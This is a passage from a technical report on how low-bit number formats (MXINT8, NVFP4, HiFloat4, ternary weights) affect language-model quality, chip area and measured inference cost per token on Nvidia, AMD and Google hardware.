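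Estimates of circuit area also leave out software. A new format needs compilers, mathematical libraries and often a retrained model. Luo and Sun's algorithm can't save energy on any GPU without new circuits, and AetherFloat needs both new circuits and retraining.

Saving energy lowers the electricity bill, which is only one part of a data centre's cost, and saving silicon lowers the vendor's costs but not necessarily its prices. Production accounts for only about a quarter of the price of Nvidia's products, and that quarter covers memory and packaging as well as the processor. If smaller circuits cut the production cost by a tenth, the saving would be about 2.5% of the price, and Nvidia could keep all of it. Buyers gain more from an FP4 chip if it does twice the work at the same price, but finding out how often that happens requires measuring cost per token on working systems.

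## Controlled experiments on how few bits models need

Low-precision arithmetic helps only if models still work well with fewer bits. Researchers test this by running or training the same model at several precisions with everything else held the same. The results agree fairly well down to 4 bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 barely reduces quality. Going to 4 bits reduces it a little, and long 4-bit training runs have stayed stable only when developers kept the most sensitive layers in higher precision. Below 4 bits, the best-controlled comparisons involve small models.

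Most of the experiments report a model's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A relative loss gap of 1% means the low-precision model's loss is 1% higher than the baseline's.

### Why small blocks favour integers

Chip makers have mostly chosen floating point for low-bit AI arithmetic because activations contain outliers. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether that choice still makes sense with block scaling. They were mainly from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

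Their explanation is based on the crest factor, a block's largest value divided by its typical (root-mean-square) size. Suppose the typical size is 1 and the largest value is 2.5. INT8 scales the largest value to 127, so a typical value becomes about 51, and rounding it to a whole number changes it by at most 1%. If the largest value is 60 instead, a typical value becomes about 2, and rounding can change it by a quarter. FP8 has 3 mantissa bits, so its rounding error is up to about 6% of each number, whether the number is large or small. INT8 is therefore more accurate when the crest factor is low, and FP8 when it is high.

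Chen and colleagues worked out where the two formats cross over. They measured accuracy as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where 20 more decibels means a rounding error ten times smaller. For integers with b bits, the ratio is roughly

4.78 + 6.02b − 20 log₁₀ρ − 20 log₁₀κ,

where κ is the crest factor and ρ is the loss from rounding the scale factor up to a power of two, which they set at 1.5. For INT8 this comes to 49.4 − 20 log₁₀κ. A floating-point format with M mantissa bits and plenty of range gets 13.8 + 6.02M, or 31.9 for FP8, at any crest factor. The two are equal when κ is 7.55.

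The crest factor can't get that high in a small block, because the largest value also counts towards the typical size. It is at most the square root of the number of values, or 5.7 for a block of 32. By this estimate, INT8 should beat FP8 in every block of the standard MX size.

Measurements from a real model fit the estimate. The researchers ran eight passages of text through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the weights, activations and gradients in all 224 linear layers. A quarter of the recorded matrices had a crest factor of about 12 or more when thousands of numbers shared one scale factor, 2.96 or more with blocks of 32 numbers, and 2.39 or more with blocks of 16. MXINT8, the integer version of MXFP8, had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 40.4 decibels, against 31.5 for MXFP8. These ratios correspond to rounding errors of about 1.0% and 2.7% of the typical value.

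At 4 bits the crossover is much lower, because INT4 has only seven positive values to spread over the whole range, while FP4 puts more of its values near zero. MXINT4 should outperform floating point only below a crest factor of 2.04, and NVINT4, an integer version of NVFP4, only below 2.39.

### The test on 12 models

Chen and colleagues then converted 12 open models from BF16 to each format, without retraining or calibration. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters; eight came from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and four from Meta's Llama series. The researchers compared each converted model's predictions with those of the BF16 original using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

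The researchers ran each test with and without a random Hadamard rotation. The rotation multiplies each block by a matrix whose entries differ only in sign, which spreads an outlier over the whole block. For example, the block (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). Both inputs to a multiplication get the same rotation, so it cancels out in the result. The crest factors in the table are upper quartiles from Llama-3.1-8B.

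| Comparison | Integers should win below | Crest factor | Integer wins out of 12 | Crest factor after rotation | Integer wins after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXINT8 and MXFP8 | 7.55 | 2.96 | 12 | 2.36 | 12 |
| MXINT6 and MXFP6 | 1.96 | 2.96 | 0 | 2.36 | 1 |
| MXINT4 and MXFP4 | 2.04 | 2.96 | 0 | 2.36 | 0 |
| NVINT4 and NVFP4 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 0 | 2.11 | 12 |

The 8-bit result is clear. The reversal in the last row is weaker than it looks, because rotation made NVFP4 worse on 11 of the 12 models, so an NVFP4 user would normally skip it. If each format is used with or without rotation, whichever suits it better, NVINT4 and NVFP4 have six wins each in the study's detailed figures.

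On Llama-3.1-8B without rotation, going from 8 bits to 4 increased divergence from the original model far more than choosing the worse format at either width. The divergence, in millionths, was 82 for MXINT8, 359 for MXFP8, 3,718 for NVFP4 and 4,224 for NVINT4.

### Training in 8 bits

The study also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, each from scratch in BF16, MXFP8 and MXINT8. Accuracy is the average over six common-sense reasoning tests.

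| Model | Format | Loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | BF16 | 2.6727 | 56.89 |
| | MXFP8 | 2.6767 | 56.86 |
| | MXINT8 | 2.6758 | 57.02 |
| 3 billion parameters | BF16 | 2.4794 | 64.45 |
| | MXFP8 | 2.4821 | 64.05 |
| | MXINT8 | 2.4812 | 64.30 |

Both 8-bit formats came within 0.15% of the BF16 loss. MXINT8's loss was 0.001 lower than MXFP8's at both sizes, but the researchers report no repeated runs, so this small difference could be due to chance.

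Integer training produced biased gradients until INT8 values were limited to the range -127 to 127. INT8 normally also includes -128, and this extra negative value caused the bias. Scaling should never produce 128, but BF16 is so coarse that dividing a number by 1/127 of itself gave 128 instead of 127 in 17% of trials.

### The modelled cost of integer chips

Chen and colleagues compared the chip area and energy each format needs by counting the logic gates in a matrix unit for that format and applying figures from a library for a modern TSMC manufacturing process. The table shows the results at equal throughput.

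| Format | Energy | Area |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MXINT8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| NVFP4 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| NVINT4 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

They also modelled a chip that handles both 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and runs 4-bit twice as fast. A design with MXINT8 and NVINT4 used 25% less energy and 34% less area than one with MXFP8 and NVFP4, mainly because integer circuits for the two widths can share more parts.

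These estimates cover only the matrix unit. The model leaves out registers, wiring and the circuits that convert numbers into the low-bit format, and it assumes that every gate switches equally often. On a chip that spends a third of its power on arithmetic, a 37% cut in arithmetic energy saves about 12% of the chip's total power.

At 8 bits, integers scaled in small blocks look more accurate and cheaper than the floating-point formats that Nvidia's Blackwell chips support. A rival chip designer could exploit this, but so could Nvidia, whose own experimental chip already ran INT4 with block scaling.

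### Pretraining in 4 bits

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is a harder test than inference because rounding errors feed into every later step. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compared two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model, each trained on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8. Nvidia's method had four parts:

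- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stayed in BF16. Training diverged when Nvidia put every linear layer in 4 bits.
- A random Hadamard rotation spread out outliers in the step that computes the weights' gradients.
- Each 16 × 16 square of weights shared one scale factor. The backward calculation reads the weight matrix sideways, so with ordinary blocks the same weight would round to different values in the two directions.
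- Gradients were rounded at random, in proportion to distance. A value of 2.25, between FP4's 2 and 3, becomes 2 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, which is right on average.

Removing any one of these made the loss worse.

The NVFP4 model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, NVFP4 scored 62.58% and FP8 62.62%. NVFP4 scored higher on grade-school maths (92.27% against 89.08%) and lower on coding (56.67% against 59.52%), which Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

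The layers left in BF16 also reduce the speed gain. According to the same report, matrix multiplication on Nvidia's GB200 systems runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as fast in FP4. If 15% of the work stays in BF16 and the rest runs in FP4, the total time is 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 36% of the BF16 time, compared with 50% for FP8 throughout. This mix is about 1.4 times as fast as FP8, whereas FP4 throughout would be twice as fast. On the newer GB300, where FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, the gain over FP8 is about 1.7 times instead of 3. Keeping the sensitive layers in MXFP8, which Nvidia also suggests, would raise the gains to about 1.7 times on the GB200 and 2.3 on the GB300.

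Chen and colleagues' BF16 runs give a rough estimate of how much extra computing it takes to make up a loss gap. Their larger run used about six times as much computing as their smaller one and reached a 7.2% lower loss. If loss follows a power law between those two points, making up a 1% gap takes about 27% more computing, and a 1.5% gap takes about 43% more. A 1.5% gap would then cancel a 1.4-fold speedup. Larger models probably need an even bigger increase, because their loss falls more slowly as computing grows. Nvidia found that switching to higher precision for the last phase of training narrowed the gap.

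Later recipes narrow the gap to BF16. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, a study by Nvidia and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, combined the best parts of several methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, on up to 1 trillion tokens each. With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, the final gaps to BF16 were under 1.2% and under 0.81%, 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 method. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), by researchers working independently of Nvidia's project, reports similar gaps of 0.94% with Nvidia's method and 0.59% with a modified version.

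Agrusa and colleagues also found that short tests are misleading. Their 8-billion-parameter model diverged when every layer was in NVFP4, but only after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early.

The largest 4-bit training run with published results produced Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens with the recipe it had used for the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Training a second model in BF16 for comparison would have doubled the cost, so Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared its loss with that of the main run.

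The average gap was below 0.4%. At the end of the three branches it was 0.33%, 0.34% and 0.03%, but the last figure is hard to interpret because training was becoming unstable in both formats by then. The design also can't detect damage that NVFP4 did in the first few trillion tokens if 74 billion tokens of BF16 couldn't repair it. Still, the experiment is good evidence that 4-bit pretraining works at a scale close to that of commercial models.

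### HiFloat4 on Huawei's chips

Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, has its own 4-bit format, HiFloat4. It uses blocks of 64 numbers, with one scale factor for the whole block, one for each group of 8 and one for each group of 4. Each number has 1 exponent bit and 2 mantissa bits, the reverse of FP4's split. Including scale factors, the format takes 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4.

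Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, trained three models on 50 billion tokens in BF16 and in each of three 4-bit formats, with the best settings they found for each. The table gives the relative loss gap to BF16.

| Model | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu, 1 billion parameters | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |
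| Qwen3 mixture-of-experts, 30 billion | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |

HiFloat4 and NVFP4 are nearly tied, and Taghian and colleagues say the difference could be due to chance. They put more weight on how many stabilising techniques each format needs. On the 1-billion-parameter model, HiFloat4 had a gap of 1.55% with no stabilising techniques, while MXFP4 had a gap of 1.79% with three. NVFP4 diverged without an extra scale factor for each whole matrix, and had a gap of 2.00% with that factor alone. But Nvidia's definition of NVFP4 includes this scale factor, so counting it as a stabilising technique favours Huawei's HiFloat4.

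The more serious problem is that the run was too short. Taghian and colleagues put every linear layer except the embedding and output layers in 4 bits, the same setting in which Agrusa and colleagues saw NVFP4 training diverge after 300 billion tokens. A run of 50 billion tokens would have ended before that failure, so it can't show that HiFloat4 avoids it.

No Huawei chip runs HiFloat4 natively yet. The experiments simulated its rounding on chips that calculated in BF16, so they don't show the format's speed or energy use. They do suggest that a rival can match Nvidia's 4-bit format on quality.

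### The precision scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues added the number of bits as a third input. They trained 465 small models, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters and on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and checked the formula on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

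For training, the formula treats low precision as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters and P-bit weights behaves like one with

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. Low-precision activations and attention shrink the effective size further in the same way. Halving the bits makes training cheaper, and the developer can spend the saving on a bigger model, so training a larger model in lower precision can be the better use of a budget. The gain runs out at some point, and the researchers concluded that training below 4 bits may be a mistake.

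Their better-known finding concerns models trained in 16 bits and quantized afterwards. The added loss was roughly

C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits after quantization, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depends mostly on tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor. More training data improves the original model but makes it more fragile, and past a certain point extra data makes the quantized model worse. The researchers suggest that a heavily trained model packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more.

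If that holds for large models, it would make cheap inference harder, because developers often save money on inference by training small models on far more data than is efficient for training. Kumar and colleagues put Llama-3-8B at about 2,000 tokens per parameter. But by the same formula, very large models should be easier to quantize. Nemotron 3 Ultra had about 36 tokens per parameter, or about 360 counting only active parameters. The 2024 experiments don't show which figure to use for mixture-of-experts models.

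Later work supports parts of the law. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses a much simpler kind of model mathematically and finds that one kind of quantization adds an error and reduces the effective amount of training data. This loss of effective data is different from the lost parameters in the 2024 formula. In Agrusa and colleagues' runs with every layer in 4 bits, the gap to BF16 grew throughout training. This is consistent with damage that rises with data, although these models trained in low precision from the start.

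Chen and colleagues' test on 12 models is less favourable to the 2024 law, though they didn't design it to check the law. Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of data, so under the law the larger one should lose less when quantized. But after conversion to NVFP4, the larger model's predictions moved almost three times as far from the original's as the smaller model's did (10,544 millionths against 3,718). Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model, although the tests differ in important ways. The law covers weights quantized with a careful algorithm, while Chen and colleagues also converted activations and used no calibration.

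### DeepSeek V4 Pro in FP8 and NVFP4

Careful quantization of a very large model can work well. In August 2026 Nvidia released an NVFP4 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model with 1.65 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. Nvidia quantized the weights and activations of the linear layers after training, using sample text to set the scales. Nvidia (2026) published scores with the model that compare it with the FP8 version.

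| Benchmark | What it tests | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 88.51 | 88.42 |
| AA-LCR | Recall from long documents | 68.67 | 69.33 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Customer service with tools | 96.49 | 98.25 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 53.45 | 53.75 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 76.53 | 75.68 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Software tasks in a terminal | 51.39 | 50.69 |

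NVFP4 scores higher on three tests and lower on three. Its average is 0.2 points higher, which is too small a difference to show an improvement. Four of the six tests were run once, AA-LCR twice and IFBench four times. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the difference on τ²-Bench is one task out of 57.

The scores rule out a large loss on these tasks but not a drop of a few points. The baseline is FP8, so the comparison does not measure any loss from reducing 16 bits to 8. Nvidia also has an interest in the result, since it sells the chips that run NVFP4.

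### Ternary models

The boldest claims are about ternary weights. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, which is trained with ternary weights from the start. They reported that BitNet matched the perplexity and benchmark performance of full-precision models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. This is the right kind of comparison, but the largest matched pair had only 3 billion parameters.

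Microsoft trained its next model on more data but tested it against a weaker control. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens. Microsoft compared it with other developers' full-precision models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, with other 1-bit models, and with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, both in BF16 and quantized to INT4 with two standard methods. BitNet scored better overall than the INT4 versions while using less memory. At 1.58 bits each, its 2 billion weights take up about 0.4 GB, against 0.75 GB for Qwen's 1.5 billion weights in INT4. The comparison shows that BitNet is a good small model, but the models also differ in training data, design and size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights on performance. Microsoft could have isolated that effect by training a full-precision version of BitNet on the same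 4 trillion tokens.

Small controlled studies can also mislead. *TernaryLM* (2026) compares a 132-million-parameter ternary model with an otherwise identical FP32 one. The FP32 model's perplexity was 3.51 times as high on new text as on its training text, while the ternary model's was 1.05 times as high. The FP32 model had apparently memorised a small dataset, and coarse weights made memorising harder. A large model trained on trillions of tokens has less of this problem.

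Ternary models grew in 2026:

- OpenBMB's *BitCPM CANN 3B* belongs to a family that the Chinese open-source group trained on Huawei chips. According to a summary of the release, *BitCPM-CANN*, the models have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and keep 95.7 to 97.2% of full-precision performance across 11 benchmarks.
- PrismML (2026), a company in California, released 1-bit and ternary versions of Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that would take up 54 GB at 16 bits. The 1-bit version takes up 3.9 GB.
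- DeepGrove's Maple, a ternary reasoning model that *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites, has 20 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token.
- Microsoft's BitNet researchers moved into speech recognition. Xu, Song and colleagues, in *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report*, combine a ternary language model with an INT8 audio component, and aim it at ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

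PrismML's model has the most informative scores, because they are compared with those of the original model in FP16. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports that the ternary version scored 93.40 in maths, against 95.33 for the original, and 85.96 in coding, against 88.74. These drops of less than three points mean about 41% more errors in maths and 25% more in coding. The losses were larger on agentic tasks, instruction following and images. Agentic tasks are long chains of steps in which one error can spoil the rest, and they are a growing part of what customers pay for.

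The evidence doesn't show that ternary weights preserve model quality, and the losses reported for 2026 models are a few percent or more. A customer might well accept that on a phone, where the alternative is no model at all. Customers are less likely to accept it in a data centre, where 4-bit formats save much of the same memory with a smaller loss of quality.

### Noisy benchmarks and missing models

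Developers usually support a new format with benchmark scores, which are poor at detecting small drops in quality. Agrusa and colleagues trained the same model with the same recipe three times. The final training loss varied by 0.06% or less, but the 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score varied by 9.8% of its value. A match on MMLU-Pro, like the one Nvidia reported in 2025, is therefore much weaker evidence than a match in training loss.

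Easy tests can also hide severe damage from low precision. According to Neurohive, a conventional 2-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88.93 on MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, but only 57.5 on AIME, a maths competition that demands long reasoning. PrismML's ternary version scored at least 87.5 on AIME. Most pretraining experiments use short multiple-choice tests because a model fresh from pretraining can't do much else. Their results are weak evidence of how the finished model will perform over hours of autonomous work.

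Evidence on the later stages of training is also thin. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, NVFP4 performed about as well as BF16 in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. But Agrusa and colleagues say they did not test post-training, and Taghian and colleagues say 4-bit precision is unexplored in reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and act.

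None of these experiments includes a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest substitutes are the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron for training and DeepSeek V4 Pro for inference, and Nvidia ran both tests. The closed developers can afford matched runs at full scale and have good reason to do them, but outsiders see only the formats these companies end up using, and often not even those.

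## Measured cost per token on chips in use

Benchmarks on working systems show that native 4-bit arithmetic cuts the cost per token by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3.3, depending on the chip, the load and the format it replaces. Part of the saving in arithmetic therefore carries over to the whole system. But most of the tests also changed something besides the number format, and the chips that showed the saving were GPUs.

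### How InferenceX turns speed into cost

Most of the public data comes from InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a test program that sends requests to a model and keeps a fixed number running at once, such as 4, 16 or 64. The prompts are random, so the chip can't save work by reusing earlier calculations. SemiAnalysis repeats the test with different numbers of GPUs per copy of the model, and reruns it as the software changes.

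Each run gives one figure for tokens per second per GPU and one for interactivity. SemiAnalysis keeps the runs that no other run beats on both measures and draws a curve through them, which lets it compare chips at the same interactivity. It then converts speed into cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, processed 3,879 tokens per second in one run, or about 14 million an hour. At $1.95 an hour, that comes to $0.140 per million tokens.

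The token count includes prompts as well as replies. In that run, each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and a reply of about 1,000, so prompts made up eight-ninths of the total. Dividing the full cost by the reply tokens alone gives about $1.26 per million tokens.

The hourly cost is an estimate from SemiAnalysis's model of what a chip costs to own, usually over a four-year life. Electricity and data-centre space normally make up less than 20% of it. The largest part is the chip vendor's profit margin, which Chen and his co-authors put at up to 75% of the price for some vendors and below 50% for others. Cost per token therefore depends on Nvidia's pricing as well as its engineering.

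### The Kimi test

SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports a May 2026 test on two Kimi models that share an architecture and have a trillion parameters each. The test compared the B200 with the H200, an older Nvidia GPU without FP4 circuits, using the same serving software, vLLM. The INT4 runs used the weights as released by Moonshot, Kimi's developer, and the NVFP4 runs used a converted copy.

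| Tokens per second per user | H200, INT4 | B200, INT4 | B200, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $0.413 | $0.343 | $0.140 |
| 40 | $0.453 | $0.397 | $0.154 |
| 60 | $0.569 | $0.566 | $0.206 |
| 80 | $0.811 | $0.766 | $0.286 |

At 40 tokens per second per user, NVFP4 on the B200 cost about a third as much per token as INT4 on the H200 and 39% as much as INT4 on the B200.

With INT4 on both chips, the B200 cost only 12% less per token than the older chip at 40 tokens per second and no less at 60, because its hourly cost is 38% higher ($1.95 against $1.41). A buyer who couldn't use NVFP4 would have had little reason to upgrade for this model, which supports the view that new formats help Nvidia sell new GPUs.

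### Memory bandwidth, memory capacity and format

Working back from the costs at 40 tokens per second, the three setups processed about 865, 1,364 and 3,517 tokens per second per GPU. The total gain is therefore about 4.1-fold before the higher hourly cost, and SemiAnalysis explains it with three factors:

- **Memory bandwidth.** The B200 reads its HBM 1.67 times as fast as the H200. The measured gain between the two chips in INT4 was 1.58-fold at this interactivity and 1.70-fold at a lower one.
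- **Format.** SemiAnalysis puts the gain from NVFP4 circuits at about twofold.
- **Memory capacity.** Four B200s can hold a copy of the model with room to spare, whereas H200s need eight. Splitting the model across fewer GPUs means less communication between them for each token. SemiAnalysis gives no figure for this, but 1.67 × 2 leaves about 1.2 to explain.

Under this split, the capacity gain comes from the B200's larger memory, but in the measurements it appears as a gain from the format. INT4 weights take up no more space than NVFP4 weights, so four B200s could have held the INT4 model too, but every INT4 run used eight. The 2.6-fold gap between the two formats on the B200 therefore includes the effect of using fewer GPUs for NVFP4.

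Only one pair of runs avoids this problem. With eight B200s and four simultaneous requests, NVFP4 processed 532 tokens per second per GPU, 19% more than INT4's 447. Running the same four requests on four GPUs raised NVFP4 throughput per GPU by a further 78%, to 947 tokens per second, while replies slowed by only 11%. At this light load, the number of GPUs affected throughput per GPU much more than the number format did.

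The number format probably matters more at heavier loads, when chips spend more of their time on arithmetic. Published runs at equal load per GPU are consistent with this, but they compare eight GPUs with four.

| Requests per GPU | INT4 on eight GPUs (tokens per second per GPU) | NVFP4 on four GPUs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 947 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 969 | 1,537 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1,351 | 2,319 | 1.72 |
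| 8 | 1,791 | 3,203 | 1.79 |

Each user's replies sped up by about as much. An operator who doesn't need faster replies can instead add users until interactivity falls back to its old level. At 40 tokens per second per user, a B200 could serve four requests at once in INT4 and between 8 and 16 in NVFP4. The 1.7- or 1.8-fold gain at equal load therefore becomes a 2.6-fold gain at equal interactivity. Karfakis and colleagues found the same indirect benefit in simulations.

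### What "INT4" means in these tests

These results don't show that integer arithmetic is slower than floating point, because the INT4 runs still multiplied in 16 bits. SemiAnalysis' *INT4* explains that the label refers to W4A16, meaning 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. A B200 can do 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 9,000 trillion in FP4, so the INT4 runs could use only a quarter of the arithmetic speed available in FP4.

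The Kimi test reflects Nvidia's choice of circuits for the B200. A fair test of integers would need a chip that multiplies 4-bit integers directly, which by Chen and Wu's count takes fewer gates than multiplying NVFP4 numbers.

Output quality also differed between the runs. The NVFP4 version rounded weights that Moonshot had already rounded to INT4, and also rounded activations to 4 bits. SemiAnalysis published no accuracy scores with the cost figures, and it warns readers to check accuracy before comparing the two formats. The NVFP4 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well as the FP8 version, so the accuracy loss may be small in this case too. However, Nvidia prepared that model with its own calibration.

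Speed tests can also miss outright errors. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's own serving software, TensorRT-LLM, was running DeepSeek V4 Pro with a routine written for a smaller model. Nvidia's engineers had removed the check that blocked this, so the software kept running and produced invalid text. The problem lasted more than a week. SemiAnalysis has since built accuracy checks into every result of AgentX, the newer benchmark introduced in August in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

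### FP8 against NVFP4 on the same chip

The B200 has native circuits for both FP8 and FP4, so comparing the two formats on that chip shows the value of fewer bits more clearly. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H100 FP8 on MiniMax-M2.5* makes this comparison with a model of 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token. On the B200, NVFP4 was 1.65 times as cost-effective as FP8 at 22 tokens per second per user and 2.77 times as cost-effective at 110. At the higher speed, a million tokens cost $0.74 on the older H100 in FP8, $0.25 on the B200 in FP8 and $0.091 on the B200 in NVFP4.

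Two of the runs, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8, each used two B200s to serve 128 simultaneous requests. The NVFP4 run processed 62% more tokens per second per GPU (16,257 against 10,054). The FP4 circuits are rated at twice the speed of the FP8 circuits, so NVFP4 achieved more than half of the possible gain at this heavy load.

At higher interactivity, NVFP4 also reduced the number of GPUs needed, this time because of the format. The weights take up about 230 GB in FP8, which is more than the 180 GB of memory on a single B200, but about 129 GB in NVFP4, so they fit on one chip.

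Much of the gap between the two GPU generations comes from software. In FP8 the B200 was 2.94 times as cost-effective as the H100, but its faster arithmetic and higher price should have made it only about 1.5 times as cost-effective. SemiAnalysis attributes the rest to a faster routine for mixture-of-experts models, which an Nvidia engineer added to vLLM for Blackwell chips in March 2026. The H100 might do better with an equally good routine.

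SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, an index of the benchmark's results, lists a similar test on the Chinese model GLM-5. The newer chip alone multiplied cost-effectiveness by about 1.2, and switching to NVFP4 multiplied it by a further 2.4 to 3.0.

Networking can matter as much as the number format. Kimi K2.5 in NVFP4 peaked at 4,021 tokens per second per GPU on ordinary B200 servers. At the same precision, it peaked at 12,587, about three times as many, on the GB200 NVL72, a rack in which Nvidia links 72 Blackwell GPUs.

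### AMD's and Google's chips

AMD's MI355X also calculates natively in FP4. SemiAnalysis has run the Kimi models on it in both formats, with prompts and replies of about 1,000 tokens each. The table combines SemiAnalysis' *MI355X* and *B200*, which use the same workload.

| Chip | Tokens per second per user | FP4 cost per million tokens | INT4 cost per million tokens | INT4 cost divided by FP4 cost |
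|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 39 | $0.391 | $0.817 | 2.1 |
| MI355X | 54 | $0.658 | $1.221 | 1.9 |
| MI355X | 70 | $0.759 | $1.801 | 2.4 |
| B200 | 55 | $0.509 | $1.569 | 3.1 |
| B200 | 73 | $0.756 | $2.367 | 3.1 |
| B200 | 91 | $1.058 | $3.449 | 3.3 |

The costs are higher than in the May test because half of the tokens here are replies, which take more chip time per token than prompts.

Which chip costs less per token depends on the number format. At about 55 tokens per second, AMD's chip was 22% cheaper in INT4, while Nvidia's was 23% cheaper in FP4. At just over 70 tokens per second, AMD's chip was still much cheaper in INT4, but the two cost the same in FP4.

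AMD's smaller gap between formats is probably the better estimate of the benefit of native 4-bit arithmetic. The published speeds and request counts imply that the B200 ran INT4 on eight GPUs and FP4 on four, whereas the MI355X used the same number for both. SemiAnalysis picks the best available setup for each format, so other settings may still differ, such as whether the system uses speculative decoding (drafting several tokens ahead and then checking them).

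Nvidia's rivals have done better in FP8. The index lists GLM-5 as up to 40% cheaper to run on the MI355X than on the B200. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model.

Running everything in FP8 makes the comparison even but leaves the FP4 circuits in Nvidia's chips idle. If NVFP4 helped on Qwen 3.5 by even a factor of 1.65, the smallest gain in the MiniMax results, it would eliminate the TPU's lead. In these tests, the move from 8 bits to 4 has helped Nvidia against its rivals, which is the opposite of what the case against GPU vendors implies.

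The pattern has exceptions. The index also lists an agentic test on the larger Kimi K3 in which AMD's MI355X cost less per token than Nvidia's GB300 racks at some speeds. On GLM-5.3, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper at 150 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis says it would still have been cheaper if the AMD chips had been free.

### Vera Rubin's first training results

In November 2026, Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, first appeared in the training benchmarks of MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported that Rubin had already appeared in the September inference round. The training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a model to a set accuracy. A number format that made learning worse would lengthen the run, so these results control for quality in a way that the Kimi cost figures don't.

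NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300, its fastest Blackwell system, using equal numbers of GPUs.

| Model | GPUs | Rubin's speed relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 1,024 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 |
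| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 |

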